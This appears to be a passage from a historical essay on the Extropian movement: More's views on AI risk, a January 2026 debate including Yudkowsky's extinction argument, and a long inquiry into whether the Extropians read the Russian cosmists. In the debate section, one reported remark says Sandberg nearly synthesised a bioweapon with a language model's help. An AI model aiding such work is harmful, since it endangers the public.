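In the comments, More replied that he had been uneasy about multiplying too. He accepted adding for AI risks in general, but still thought a list of obstacles suited the scenario in which AI kills everyone. He also denied being against all caution. He wanted AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause, and mainly feared a central regulator that industry would capture.

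More takes the same position in his recent newsletters. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts* in June 2025. According to a summary on Reletter, he expects economics and other non-technical factors to slow AI's practical effects, much as he had argued against Vinge in 1998. In a later piece he rejected two precedents often cited for a pause, the wartime check on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He thought both cases involved small systems with measurable risks, whereas AI is worldwide and uncertain. That difference is a good reason to doubt that a pause would be easy, though not to think the danger is small.

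More has also become less excited about the near future. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts language models will lead to superintelligence or soon solve ageing. Prisco used to find the Extropians' timelines too optimistic, but he has become more excited about the near future.

### The debate of January 2026

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky argued about all this online on 9 January 2026. Mindplex published an account by a writer who says he belongs to the transhumanist camp, and Stellar Moments published a longer, unsigned summary, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). The two accounts agree on what the main positions were.

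Yudkowsky held that a superintelligence built by any "black box" method, where the builders can't inspect how the system thinks, would kill everyone. He had once hoped to design a Friendly AI from scratch, but the field had taken a different approach, and he had lost confidence that people would succeed even with a transparent system. More replied that everybody is already dying of old age, which AGI might cure, and that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could enforce a ban. He asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, should all turn against people. Yudkowsky said that an AI with "a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would be as dangerous as an AI with one. This addresses a single AI with mixed aims, but it does not fully answer More, who was also asking whether several AIs might have to make trade-offs.

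Sandberg took a middle position. He wanted several imperfect layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up, but admitted that this defence would eventually fail. In the short term, he was more worried about people misusing AI. According to Stellar Moments, he told the others that he had nearly synthesised a bioweapon using a language model. In 2000, More had considered genetic engineering too minor a danger to discuss.

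When asked about countries that break an agreement, Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China bombing North Korean data centres with conventional weapons. Yet he had some hope for uploading, an old Extropian project. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded humans could alter one of their number, check the result, and carefully work up to greater intelligence. People often start out friendly, and he thought it possible to tell whether a person made cleverer was still friendly.

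Yudkowsky said, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." This is probably true of Sandberg but less clearly true of More, who told Joy in 2000 that he and Joy disagreed about values as well as facts, and that better odds of survival would not resolve their disagreement.

### How historians weigh the Extropians

How much weight historians give the Extropians depends on where their histories begin. Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk* (2020) goes back to the Enlightenment, when people first came to think that humanity could disappear and leave a universe without values. His *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* opens around New Year 1918, with the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin watching the moon rise over the trenches and reflecting on evolution, intelligence and extinction. The Extropians' email list of the 1990s comes late in a history that long.

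Beard and Torres begin their account in the 19th century but date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, and they call its first phase transhumanist. They credit a community that formed in the late 1980s and 1990s with the help of the internet, a description that fits the Extropians. They put the founding of Yudkowsky's institute in 2005, five years too late, so their dates need some care.

Writing alone in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Émile Torres goes further and describes a "TESCREAL" movement that helped start the race to build superintelligence. The second letter stands for Extropianism, and other letters stand for transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres belonged to this movement from 2009 to 2019 and now campaigns against it, so Torres knows its later years first-hand, but not the Extropians' list in the 1990s. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) is also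 critical. It covers the futurism of Silicon Valley's billionaires, so the Extropians matter more in it than in a history of the idea of extinction.

Much of the disagreement comes from how existential risk is defined. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and defines existential risk by the loss of enormous future value, not by human extinction. A historian can tell most of the story of thought about extinction through Russell, Schell, Sagan and Leslie without mentioning an Extropian. Covering lost potential, however, means explaining why anyone would count a happy world that never became posthuman as a catastrophe, which people argued about on the Extropians' mailing list.

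## Did the Extropians read or cite the Russian cosmists?

Max More knew about Nikolai Fedorov by February 2001, but he could not remember Fedorov's name when he wanted to mention him on the list. He did remember an article about Fedorov by Mike Perry of Alcor, the cryonics organisation. Perry had studied Fedorov closely, and he counts as an Extropian himself because he also wrote for *Extropy*. There is no known evidence from before 2006 that More, Hanson, Bostrom or Yudkowsky had read a book by any of the cosmists.

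### Fedorov in the cryonics press

Perry's first article on Fedorov came out in October 1991 in Alcor's magazine *Cryonics*, under the heading "For the Record". It could not have influenced More's essay on transhumanism or the first *Extropian Principles*, because he published both in 1990. More could easily have seen the article when it came out, though, as he had belonged to Alcor since his student days and had a column in the magazine that year.

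In the summer of 1993 another cryonicist, Best, met Fedorov's followers in person, as he recounts in *1993 Trip to Russia*. He had gone to Estonia for a libertarian conference and then joined a tour of St Petersburg in honour of Ayn Rand, who came from the city. In Moscow, a Ukrainian cryobiologist, Yuri Pichugin, gave him Fedorov's *Philosophy of the Common Task* and a new collection of essays by Fedorov's followers, and invited him to the Fedorov Museum and Library, a single large room. About a dozen people came to hear about cryonics. One asked where the soul goes when a person is frozen, and another insisted that preserving the genitals mattered more than preserving the brain.

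Best admired Fedorov's God, who expects people to raise the dead and reach heaven by scientific means. He also saw why the doctrine might be bad for cryonics. People who believe that science will one day bring back everyone who has ever died don't need to pay for preservation, and Alcor charged at least $120,000 to preserve a whole body in 1995.

Best told his hosts that the closest Western equivalent of their movement was Venturism, the immortalist group to which Perry belonged. He does not mention the Extropians, though as a libertarian cryonicist he had probably heard of them by 1993. He and Perry wanted to build links between the Russians and the English-speaking cryonicists. Fedorov was obscure even in Russia. Best had asked a chemist in St Petersburg who was studying religious answers to death about Fedorov, and the chemist had never heard of him. Most Californians may not have heard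 of him either.

The next article, "The 'Russian Trace' in the History of Cryonics" (*Cryonics*, 1995), was by Michael Soloviov, a Russian biophysicist who promoted cryonics in St Petersburg. He named Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky as the best-known cosmists and added that historians had given them that label only in the 1960s, after all three had died. Soloviov also wrote that Frank Tipler's work now gave a scientific rationale for Fedorov's plan to resurrect the dead. *Extropy* had reviewed Tipler's book in issue 14.

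Soloviov's main subject was a chain of influence from Russia to the American cryonics movement:

1. In 1901 the physicist Porfiry Bakhmetiev, who had been freezing and thawing butterflies, proposed freezing people so that they could live until the 21st century.
2. In the early 1920s a small group of poets called the biocosmists demanded space flight, personal immortality and the resurrection of the dead, and they considered Bakhmetiev's method the most promising.
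3. In 1928 the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky wrote *The Bedbug*, a comedy in which an Institute for Human Resurrection thaws a man who has been frozen in a cellar for fifty years.
4. In 1962 Evan Cooper, one of the founders of American cryonics, mentioned the play in a book that proposed freezing the dead.

The chain is weaker than Soloviov thought. He inferred that Mayakovsky "had to know" Bakhmetiev's ideas, largely because their plots are alike. In the passage that Soloviov quotes, Cooper names Mayakovsky's play *The Bedbug* only as a precursor, saying that the idea had perhaps occurred many times in imaginative literature and that the play was one place to find it. Soloviov himself says that Robert Ettinger, whose books More recommended, was inspired by a 1931 American story, "The Jameson Satellite". Soloviov could not say what had inspired the story's author.

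Perry had helped Soloviov prepare and edit the article, and the following spring he wrote his own about Fedorov. In "The Federov File", which *Cryonics* sent to press on 11 April 1996, he called Fedorov "the grandfather of immortalism" and told the story of his life. Fedorov slept on a trunk with a book for a pillow and gave away the furniture his friends bought him. He would not let anyone draw him, so the painter Leonid Pasternak sketched him in the library from behind a stack of books. Perry had hoped to sculpt a bust from a copy of Fedorov's death mask, but the Fedorov Society in Russia told him the mask was lost, so he paid $62 for thirteen pictures instead.

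Most of Perry's sources were in English, including George M. Young's 1979 introduction to Fedorov, a 1976 dissertation and the 1990 volume of translations. He had read Young carefully enough to notice that Fedorov had misquoted Dostoevsky. In an anonymous preface of 1897, Fedorov quoted Dostoevsky, by then dead, as declaring that "the most essential thing" is the duty to resurrect our ancestors. Perry compared this with the original letter, in which Dostoevsky called this duty the most essential thing in an account he had received of an unnamed thinker's ideas. That thinker was Fedorov, so the preface attributed Fedorov's own doctrine to Dostoevsky.

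This is evidence of the best grade, because Perry quotes a text and argues with it. It shows that he knew Fedorov's work well, but not that he got his opinions from it. He took seriously the resurrection of people who had never been frozen, "at least as a possibility in a more remote future", but did not say who had first persuaded him of it. He also made Fedorov sound rather modern. In Perry's summary, scientists would rebuild the dead from surviving information and whatever else they could infer, whereas in Siddiqi's account they have to collect the scattered particles of the dead. Perry's version is much closer to the ideas of people who hoped to copy their minds into computers.

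The circles around *Cryonics* and *Extropy* were small and overlapped a good deal. Perry wrote for issues 9 and 17 of *Extropy*, and the issue of *Cryonics* with Soloviov's article advertised issue 15. In version 2.6 of the *Principles*, More thanks three people for their comments on drafts. One of them, Ralph Whelan, published both Soloviov's article and "The Federov File" as editor of *Cryonics*. Another, Derek Ryan, had taken part in an interview with Ettinger for the magazine. In late 1995 Alcor had 373 members who had arranged to be frozen and 573 associate members, and the Extropy Institute had about 360 members.

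So at least one of More's advisers had read about Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky by November 1995, two months before the date on version 2.6. But Whelan may have made his comments years earlier, and nobody has found a draft in which he mentions the Russians.

### The cradle

The *Principles* contain one possible trace of Tsiolkovsky. More predicts a "graduation" from Earth, "the cradle of human and transhuman intelligence", and expansion across the cosmos. The wording recalls Tsiolkovsky's remark that nobody can live forever in the cradle of reason.

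Tsiolkovsky and More both call the Earth a cradle, say that the mind grows up in it, and expect the mind to leave. Popular English versions of Tsiolkovsky's remark often have "the cradle of humanity", so More's "intelligence" is closer to the Russian than to the version he was most likely to have seen. But this is weak evidence of a link to the Russian, because More had his own reasons to avoid "humanity". Intelligence comes first in his definition of extropy, and he hoped that beings who were no longer human would settle space. He also writes of "graduation", which fits a school better than a cradle and suggests that he was using a stock image without thinking much about its origin.

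Soloviov's article is an unlikely source. It appeared at about the right time, but it only lists Tsiolkovsky among other names and does not quote the remark. A book about space travel is more likely, and More's reading list includes one that touches on the subject, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*. The phrase echoes Tsiolkovsky without attribution, so it is fairly likely that his words had reached More in some form, perhaps without his name attached. But it gives almost no evidence about whether More knew Tsiolkovsky's philosophy.

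### Tsiolkovsky as a rocket engineer

In August 1999 a discussion on the list about planet-sized computers, or Jupiter brains, turned to who had thought of such things first. Robert Bradbury, who worked on designs for even larger computers, brought up Tsiolkovsky. He was not sure whether Tsiolkovsky had dealt with transhumanism as such, but he knew that Tsiolkovsky's plan for space exploration, published in about 1926, included colonising other star systems.

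Leitl (1999), in *Tsiolkovsky vs. Stapledon*, replied that speculation is easy and that Tsiolkovsky deserved credit for basing his on hard science and real numbers. He gave escape velocity and multi-stage rockets as examples. He added that he had unfortunately never got round to reading any of Tsiolkovsky's works.

Writers rarely say outright that they have not read an author, and such a statement is much better evidence than silence. Leitl could still describe some of Tsiolkovsky's technical ideas because any history of rocketry covers them, so a mention of Tsiolkovsky's name is weak evidence that a writer had read him. Bradbury wondered whether Tsiolkovsky had dealt with transhumanism, so he had probably not come across Tsiolkovsky's belief that a perfected humanity would one day turn into immortal radiation. Both men knew of Tsiolkovsky as an engineer, but neither gives any sign of knowing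 his philosophy, which is the part of his work that matters for cosmism.

### The Bernal thread

The clearest evidence about what More knew comes from a discussion of the British physicist J. D. Bernal. On 28 February 2001 Davis (2001), in *JD Bernal*, told the list that he had found a remarkable book by Bernal, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), which predicted colonies in space and the gradual replacement of the human body by machinery. Davis had started with the Dyson sphere, a shell of structures that captures all the energy of a star. He learned that Dyson had taken the idea from the novelist Olaf Stapledon, and then read that Stapledon had taken his from Bernal. "This guy's too extropian for you all not to have heard of him before," he wrote.

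More answered 39 minutes later. He agreed that historians of transhumanism too often forgot Bernal, and admitted that he sometimes did too. He added, "There is also the Russian philosopher whose name refuses to surface at the moment". He said this philosopher had advocated physical immortality in the late 19th century, and that Perry had written "an excellent historical article about him some years ago".

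Somebody then suggested Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik doctor and novelist who hoped to rejuvenate people with blood transfusions. The same person doubted the guess, and had already looked through an encyclopaedia of science fiction without success. The message survives only as a quotation in a later one, where the heading attributes it to "Max", probably by mistake. In it, the heading of the message it answers puts the day before the month, whereas More's mail program put the month first, so the author was more likely another subscriber, perhaps from outside the United States. More replied, "It just surfaced -- Fedorov." He thought this was right but had to go out, and promised to check the spelling and details later.

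The next morning Whitaker (2001), in *Fedorov reference*, supplied the first name, Nikolai. He too knew about Fedorov from Perry, and recalled that Perry had written a long article for *Cryonics* before Alcor had a website. Whitaker also found several web pages, including the full text of a story credited to Fedorov, "One Evening in the Year 2217", which he called a "gem". He noticed that the story dated from 1906, three years after Fedorov's death. A different Nikolai Fedorov wrote it. Whitaker was sure Perry could help and sent him a copy of the message, but no reply is known.

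In these messages, More and Whitaker both identified Fedorov by Perry's article. The only writing either credited to him was the story, which was not his. More remembered him as an advocate of physical immortality but left out the resurrection of the dead, which was the centre of Fedorov's teaching. More would hardly have forgotten the name of an author he knew as well as Nietzsche, whom he could quote at length, though he could have forgotten a name and still remembered the argument. He knew Fedorov as a forerunner, but only at second hand.

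It is harder to say when More read the article, because Perry had written two, one in October 1991 and one in 1996. Whitaker's recollection of an article from before Alcor had a website suggests the first, since the 1996 issue already refers readers to Alcor's web page. More may have meant either. If he read the earlier one when it came out, he had known about Fedorov for more than four years before version 2.6 of the *Principles* and still did not name him there. If he read only the later one, he learned about Fedorov after finishing that version. Both articles appeared after the founding documents of 1990.

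More's message is also a weak sign that Reilly Jones's history of extropic thought, a 1995 talk whose written version More had recommended to the list, did not discuss Fedorov, or at least not memorably. In the message, More called the history extensive and wanted to combine it with the institute's other histories in "one magnum opus". Yet when he needed to say where he had read about the Russian, he thought of Perry.

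Nobody else discussed Fedorov in the surviving messages. Neal Blaikie said he had spent three or four years looking for a copy of Bernal's book, which he had first come across in a polemic against space travel. Jim Fehlinger quoted Arthur C. Clarke, who thought Bernal was probably the first to suggest that people might merge with machines. The conversation then moved on to Bernal's Marxism, and a few hours after More had remembered Fedorov, the members were discussing Russia, but only its politics. Anders Sandberg quoted another member, Greg Burch, on why so many Western intellectuals of the 1920s gave the Soviet Union the benefit of the doubt, and that evening Fehlinger offered Bertrand Russell as an honourable exception.

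Sandberg considered Bernal a high point of transhumanism before the Second World War, but he was bothered by that period's "total emphasis on collective solutions", which were meant for the whole species with "no exceptions allowed". The transhumanists of his own day, he wrote, wanted to enable people to create their own destinies. His criticism would have applied even better to Fedorov, whose common task was compulsory for everyone, living or dead. An Extropian who read Fedorov carefully would have found that he shared the goal of defeating death but rejected the individual freedom that Extropians considered just as important. This may help explain why the few who had heard of Fedorov did not give him more attention.

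### Where a mention was likely

An Extropian would most naturally have brought up Fedorov when discussing Tipler, since both men expected science to raise all the dead. In a discussion called "Living Forever", in about May 2001, a member who signed himself Mitch defended the hope that future minds might undo death. He recommended Perry's book *Forever for All* because, he said, it discussed Dyson and Tipler at length. He did not mention Fedorov there, although Perry was the one Extropian who had made a study of Fedorov.

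Three years later, Robert Bradbury wrote about Moscow's Lenin Library in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, a message to the successor list. He called the library "a temple to knowledge" and ranked it among the half-dozen places that Extropians should most wish to preserve. It grew out of the Rumyantsev Museum's library, where Fedorov had worked for more than twenty years and had argued that people should preserve every record of the dead. Bradbury ended the message by praising Russia for accumulating and preserving so much information, but he did not mention Fedorov. In the same passage he offered references to papers by American and Soviet engineers. As in 1999, his interest in the Russians was mainly technical.

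Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, published in April 2005, does not mention Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, Vernadsky or the word "cosmism", either in the text or in its list of more than 80 references. This is the most important omission, because the paper covers so many other predecessors. It starts with the Epic of Gilgamesh and discusses the alchemists, Condorcet, Haldane, Bernal, Stapledon, and Benjamin Franklin's wish to be preserved in a cask of Madeira and wake up a century later.

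Bostrom comes very close to the cosmists when he describes a religious-sounding version of the singularity, which he traces from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to Tipler. Teilhard, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was leading to a "noosphere", a global consciousness. Vernadsky is the other thinker best known for that word, and Soloviov had already connected Tipler with Fedorov in 1995. Bostrom mentions neither Vernadsky nor Fedorov. He can't have left them out only because he disliked mixing science with religion, since he included Teilhard and then said that such ideas had not caught on among transhumanists.

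Suppose a historian who knew about Fedorov would include him in such a survey four times out of five. If the chance that Bostrom knew about him was one in two, the omission reduces it to one in six. These numbers are guesses, but the omission is clearly stronger evidence than the one in More's reading list, because Bostrom was writing about forerunners and More was recommending books. More had known Fedorov's name since 2001 at the latest, and Bostrom had worked with More on the *Transhumanist FAQ*. Either More never passed the name on, or Bostrom did not think it worth including. The Extropy Institute's own *TRANSHUMANIST FAQ* also includes Teilhard in its account of early ideas about the transhuman, but no cosmists.

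| Date | Trace | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 1991 | Perry's first article on Fedorov | Study of Fedorov by an Extropian |
| Summer 1993 | Best visits the Fedorov library in Moscow | Contact with cosmists, but by a cryonicist not known to be an Extropian |
| November 1995 | Soloviov's article in *Cryonics* | Study by an outsider, edited by one of More's advisers |
| January 1996 | "Cradle" in the *Principles* | Unattributed echo |
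| April 1996 | Perry's "The Federov File" in *Cryonics* | Study of Fedorov by an Extropian |
| August 1999 | Bradbury and Leitl discuss Tsiolkovsky | Forerunner named; Leitl had not read him |
| February 2001 | More recalls Fedorov | Forerunner named, from Perry's article |
| March 2001 | Whitaker looks Fedorov up | Forerunner named, with a story by another man |
| April 2005 | Bostrom's history | No trace, where a mention was likely |

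### What could overturn this

Showing that a cosmist helped shape the founders' ideas would require a reference from 1990 or earlier. More or Bell may have seen Young's introduction to Fedorov, which had been available since 1979. Only six issues of *Extropy* cover this period, and the "Extropian Resources" pages in issues 5 and 6 are the best place to start looking. An entry for Young's book there would be stronger evidence of early influence than mentions from 2001.

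A reference from the years 1991 to 1996 would change less, but it could show that Fedorov was a familiar name among the Extropians and not just a private interest of Perry's. Perry's own pieces in issues 9 and 17 might mention him, as might the review of Tipler in issue 14. More's column in *Cryonics* is worth reading for a response to Perry's article. The simplest test for the cradle phrase is to compare version 2.6 with version 2.5, which is in issue 11 of *Extropy*. If version 2.5 already has the phrase, the phrase predates Soloviov's article by about two years. The private posts that More and Hanson kept may also discuss Perry's first article, which came out a few months after the list opened.

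No known post on the public list names Vernadsky or uses the word "cosmism", but only a full-text search could rule one out. The search would need to allow for variant spellings. *Cryonics* used "Federov" in the title of Perry's article and "Fedorov" in the text, and Best's translator turned Russian cosmism into "Cosmosism". Alexander Chislenko's messages deserve particular attention because he was a Russian émigré and one of the most active members. The extropy-chat archive is also worth searching, though a mention there would come too late to show anything about the movement's origins.

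## Does the record support a line of descent from Russian cosmism?

Claims that connect transhumanism with Russian cosmism vary widely in strength. One of the boldest is in *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, a 2025 essay in New Lines Magazine. The essay places the "genesis" of transhumanism in Fedorov's bare room and reports that many transhumanists consider him "their founding saint". This account of transhumanism's origin is a claim about causes, so it requires evidence that somebody passed Fedorov's ideas on. The same year, in *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection*, BillK (2025) sent extropy-chat a report by the chatbot Perplexity that makes a much weaker claim, about dates alone, that cosmism "preceded modern transhumanism".

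The founders' papers count against the strong claim. More based his 1990 essay on Nietzsche, and in 2001 he could not remember Fedorov's name, which would be strange if he regarded Fedorov as a founder. The New Lines writer relies largely on George Young's history of the cosmists, quotes no transhumanist on Fedorov, and repeats the story that Tsiolkovsky was Fedorov's protégé, for which Siddiqi found no evidence. Fedorov, as the New Lines writer describes him, is also an unlikely founder for a libertarian movement, since he wanted a Russian Orthodox autocrat to direct the work.

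Even if "transhumanism" here means the old wish to overcome death by science, and not the movement that More named, Fedorov wasn't the first transhumanist. The French philosopher Condorcet was already writing about radically longer lives in the 1790s.

The weak claim, that Fedorov anticipated the Extropians, is true. He died in 1903, and he wanted science to abolish death. Max More accepted this when he named Fedorov as a forerunner on the list. But the claim doesn't show that Fedorov influenced the Extropians, since it would be true even if none of them had heard of him.

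Many writers use words that could mean either descent or resemblance. In *No Man's Space*, Simakova (2016) is sure that cosmism has had "an indirect impact on transhumanists", but the only transhumanist book she names came out twenty years after More's essay. In *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, a chapter of *Reactionary Worldbuilding* (Banerjee, Vint and colleagues, 2026), Genovese writes that Fedorov's ideas "motivate much of our techno-capitalist present" and calls Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jeff Bezos "American cosmists". Yet he also says he will not claim a direct connection between Fedorov and American capitalists. Ideas can't motivate people they never reached, so his claim still requires an indirect connection.

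### Krasnikov's comparison

Arseny Krasnikov, a politics student at Russia's Higher School of Economics, made a more systematic comparison in *Philosophy of Russian cosmism* (2022). The paper uses a method that the political theorist Michael Freeden developed for ideologies. Freeden sorts an ideology's concepts by importance. Core concepts occur in nearly all its texts, and the ideology would not survive without them, as liberalism would not survive without liberty. Secondary concepts, such as property and welfare in liberalism, make the core's meaning more definite and often divide one branch from another. Peripheral concepts come and go with the times, as imperialism did in liberalism.

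Krasnikov mostly compares the cores and finds four concepts in each.

| Cosmism | Transhumanism | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution is unfinished | No separate concept | Cosmists had to argue for it; transhumanists take it for granted |
| People should direct evolution | Controlled evolution | Close, but transhumanists worry more about ethics and politics |
| Immortality | Radical life extension | Closest; most cosmists want immortality at once, while transhumanists treat it as a long-term goal |
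| An ideal future world | Extropy, or endless improvement | Opposites |
| No core concept | Humanism | Fedorov was a radical humanist; Tsiolkovsky wanted to eliminate less rational forms of life |

The two groups differ mainly in how they imagine the future. The cosmists Krasnikov describes have a finished world in mind, whether it is heaven on Earth, cosmic communism or Vernadsky's noosphere. Transhumanists expect society to keep changing and improving without reaching a final form. Krasnikov suggests that the transhumanists came after the 20th century had discredited grand stories about where history was going. The Extropian documents support the contrast, since More's first principle was boundless expansion and a paradise with nothing left to improve would have appealed little to him.

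Krasnikov also points out that if transhumanism continues cosmism, one would expect transhumanists to mention it, but they do not name it even as a possible inspiration in their best-known works or in the programmes on their organisations' websites. His main example is Bostrom's 2005 history.

He nevertheless concludes that the later, "scientific" cosmism of the Soviet period helped form transhumanism, while the religious branch came to a dead end. His evidence is that transhumanists refer directly to Vernadsky and Tsiolkovsky, for which he cites one 2014 article by Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska. Citations from 2014 can't show what formed a movement whose first manifesto appeared in 1990.

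Krasnikov's closest match raises another problem for his conclusion. He finds it between the late Soviet cosmists and the democratic transhumanists around James Hughes. Both groups have an internationalist outlook and favor rational world government. But Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* came out in 2004, and the Extropians of the 1990s wanted as little government as possible. If transhumanism descended from cosmism, we would expect the resemblance to be stronger among its founders than in a later branch, but it is weaker.

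### Why similarity is not enough

Freeden's method can group two sets of ideas by similarity, but it doesn't show whether one author had read the other. People who think about death and technology will come up with some of the same hopes independently, and they may also share older sources. Both Fedorov and the Extropians grew up in countries where Christians had promised resurrection for centuries, and both wrote after Darwin.

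Similarity alone also sets no clear limit on how far back a line of descent can be traced. Dickinson College's online reference work on Russian philosophy suggests that the first monument of Russian cosmism may be the *Dove Book*, a collection of religious folk verse from around 1500 in which human thoughts come from the clouds and bodies from the moist earth. Krasnikov mentions that the origins of transhumanism may go back to the epic of Gilgamesh. These connections aren't absurd, but they are not evidence that More got his ideas from Russian folk verse.

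Shared unusual ideas are better evidence of descent than shared common ones, because two people are less likely to arrive at them independently. Fedorov's most unusual idea, a compulsory duty to resurrect all our ancestors, is missing from the *Extropian Principles*. The most distinctive Extropian ideas, such as spontaneous order and uploading, are missing from Krasnikov's account of cosmism. The ideas the two movements have in common are mostly ones they also share with many others.

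In Russia, some people use cosmism to argue against transhumanism. According to The Conversation's *Russian cosmism*, cosmism has become the basis of a new national mythology that combines a race for technological power with an alternative to Western modernity. In 2019 Valery Zorkin, the president of Russia's Constitutional Court, quoted an advocate of cosmism in a speech that called for "universal salvation". This doesn't refute a historical connection, since movements that share a source can still disagree. But it shows that people have present-day reasons for tracing such connections.

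### The indirect routes

The cosmists could have influenced people who never read them, through a chain of other writers, but each link needs its own evidence. If a chain has four links, and each independently has an even chance of being real, the chance that all four are real is one in 16.

Tsiolkovsky may have influenced More indirectly, through J. D. Bernal, then Olaf Stapledon, then Freeman Dyson. The evidence for the later steps is fairly good, since the list discussed Bernal and More quoted Dyson. The first step is unsupported, because no known letter or citation shows that Bernal had read Tsiolkovsky or Fedorov before he published his book in 1929. Bernal was a Marxist with a strong interest in the Soviet Union, so he might have heard of Tsiolkovsky, but probably not of his self-published philosophical booklets. Bostrom's history instead connects Bernal's book with an earlier British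 essay, J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus*.

Popular books about space are a more likely route, and Arthur C. Clarke wrote some of the most widely read. But the passage that Fehlinger copied to the list in 2001, from the 1963 edition of Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, names only Bernal as a forerunner. Books of this kind did make Tsiolkovsky famous as a rocket pioneer, and they repeated his remark about the cradle, which probably explains why the *Principles* echo it. His influence may well have reached the Extropians this way, but only as a slogan and some engineering. Siddiqi (2016) notes in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* that English books crediting cosmism with the Soviet space programme are now common. But according to Simakova, interest in the cosmists grew among historians of Soviet spaceflight after the fall of the Iron Curtain, too late to influence More's first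 essay.

The chain through Teilhard de Chardin and Frank Tipler starts with a real exchange of ideas. Vernadsky lectured in Paris in the early 1920s, and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy drew on his account of the biosphere when he and Teilhard worked out the idea of the noosphere. Vernadsky then took the word "noosphere" from Le Roy, so the word passed from France to Russia. Tipler later borrowed Teilhard's name for the end of history, the Omega Point, and *Extropy* reviewed Tipler's book. But the book came out in 1994, four years after More's essay, and More left it off his reading list. Tipler resembles a cosmist because he promises to resurrect everyone, which was Fedorov's idea, not Vernadsky's. Soloviov connected Tipler with Fedorov in 1995 but did not claim that Tipler had got the idea from him.

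Genovese also proposes a route through California. From about 1980 the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre at Big Sur, ran a Soviet-American exchange programme nicknamed "hot tub diplomacy", and he writes that the participants swapped visions of "cosmic immortality". The time and place fit, since More moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s. But Genovese names no Extropian who took part or who learned about cosmism from a participant.

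### When transhumanists took up cosmism

Transhumanists began to use the word "cosmism" for their own views around 2010. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and former chairman of Humanity+ (the renamed World Transhumanist Association), turned a series of blog posts from 2009 into a book, *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010). He wrote that he chose the word "basically for lack of a better one". He thought "transhumanism" put too much emphasis on humanity, "singularitarianism" committed him to one kind of future, and "futurism" was far too broad. He also thought earlier users of "cosmism" held views close to his own, but said he would largely ignore the details of what they had meant.

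In his two-page history of the word, Goertzel dates the Russian cosmists to the mid-1800s, more than a century before anyone called them that, and quotes Wikipedia on Tsiolkovsky. He doesn't mention Fedorov there. The only other user of the word he discusses is his friend Hugo de Garis, who called people "Cosmists" if they wanted to build superhuman machines. Goertzel traces the book's main theme to the science fiction and the books on Asian history and the Buddha that he read between the ages of six and nine. The first of his own principles is panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness. Tsiolkovsky believed this too, but Goertzel explains it with a phrase from the American philosopher Charles Peirce.

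One part of the book does have a likely Russian source. Goertzel adapted its "Ten Cosmist Convictions" from principles by Giulio Prisco. The sixth is that people will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". This is close to Fedorov's plan, and Prisco has since written, in Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* (2025), that the Russian cosmists influenced him "very strongly". This is direct testimony from someone who was on the list in the 1990s, but he doesn't say when the influence began. For decades he knew Fedorov only from what other people wrote, and in 2025 he was finally reading Fedorov's own words, in a French translation from 2021.

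Prisco's early praise for the *Manifesto* connected it more with California's Extropians than with Russia. Prisco (2010) wrote in *Book Review* that it contained the "real, visionary" transhumanism of the Extropy list in the 1990s. He had resigned from the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2008 because he thought the association had become too moderate, and he was glad to see its successor publish something so radical. At that point, he saw "cosmism" largely as a new name for what the Extropians had talked about.

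He later gave the Russians a bigger part. After a meeting on "Modern Cosmism" in New York in October 2015, Prisco (2015) wrote in *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism* that he must "of course" start with the Russian cosmists, and he called Goertzel's book the "Bible" of modern cosmism. IEET's *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism* (2015) summarises his talk at the meeting, in which he predicted that advanced beings might use "space-time engineering" to resurrect the dead.

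Mike Perry had known about Fedorov for much longer, but he was careful about what he claimed. Alcor (2014) published his "Russian Scientific Cosmism: A Prelude to Modern Immortalism" in the March issue of its magazine *Cryonics*. He called cryonics "a distant echo" of Fedorov's thinking, noting a likeness without explaining how the ideas might have reached cryonicists. Most of his information came from Young's 2012 book. Max More was by then president of Alcor and had a column in the same issue, so he must have been much more familiar with Fedorov's name than in 2001.

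Perry also described influence in the opposite direction. A few years after 2003, Russians founded KrioRus, the first cryonics organisation outside the United States, and its supporters included a new group of cosmists. Fedorov had wanted to raise people whose bodies had turned to dust, but these cosmists hoped to keep the body from decaying, as American cryonicists had been trying to do since the 1960s.

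Fedorov had come up on extropy-chat by May 2025, but he was hardly a familiar subject there. BillK had asked a chatbot to research him and found the result very interesting. BillK wondered whether future people should resurrect the evil as well as the good. Perry had given Fedorov's answer in 2014, that an evil nature is an affliction people can cure.

### The C in TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they hold responsible for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means modern cosmism, the kind in Goertzel's *Manifesto*. Goertzel fits their argument well because he had also edited several of the first books on AGI.

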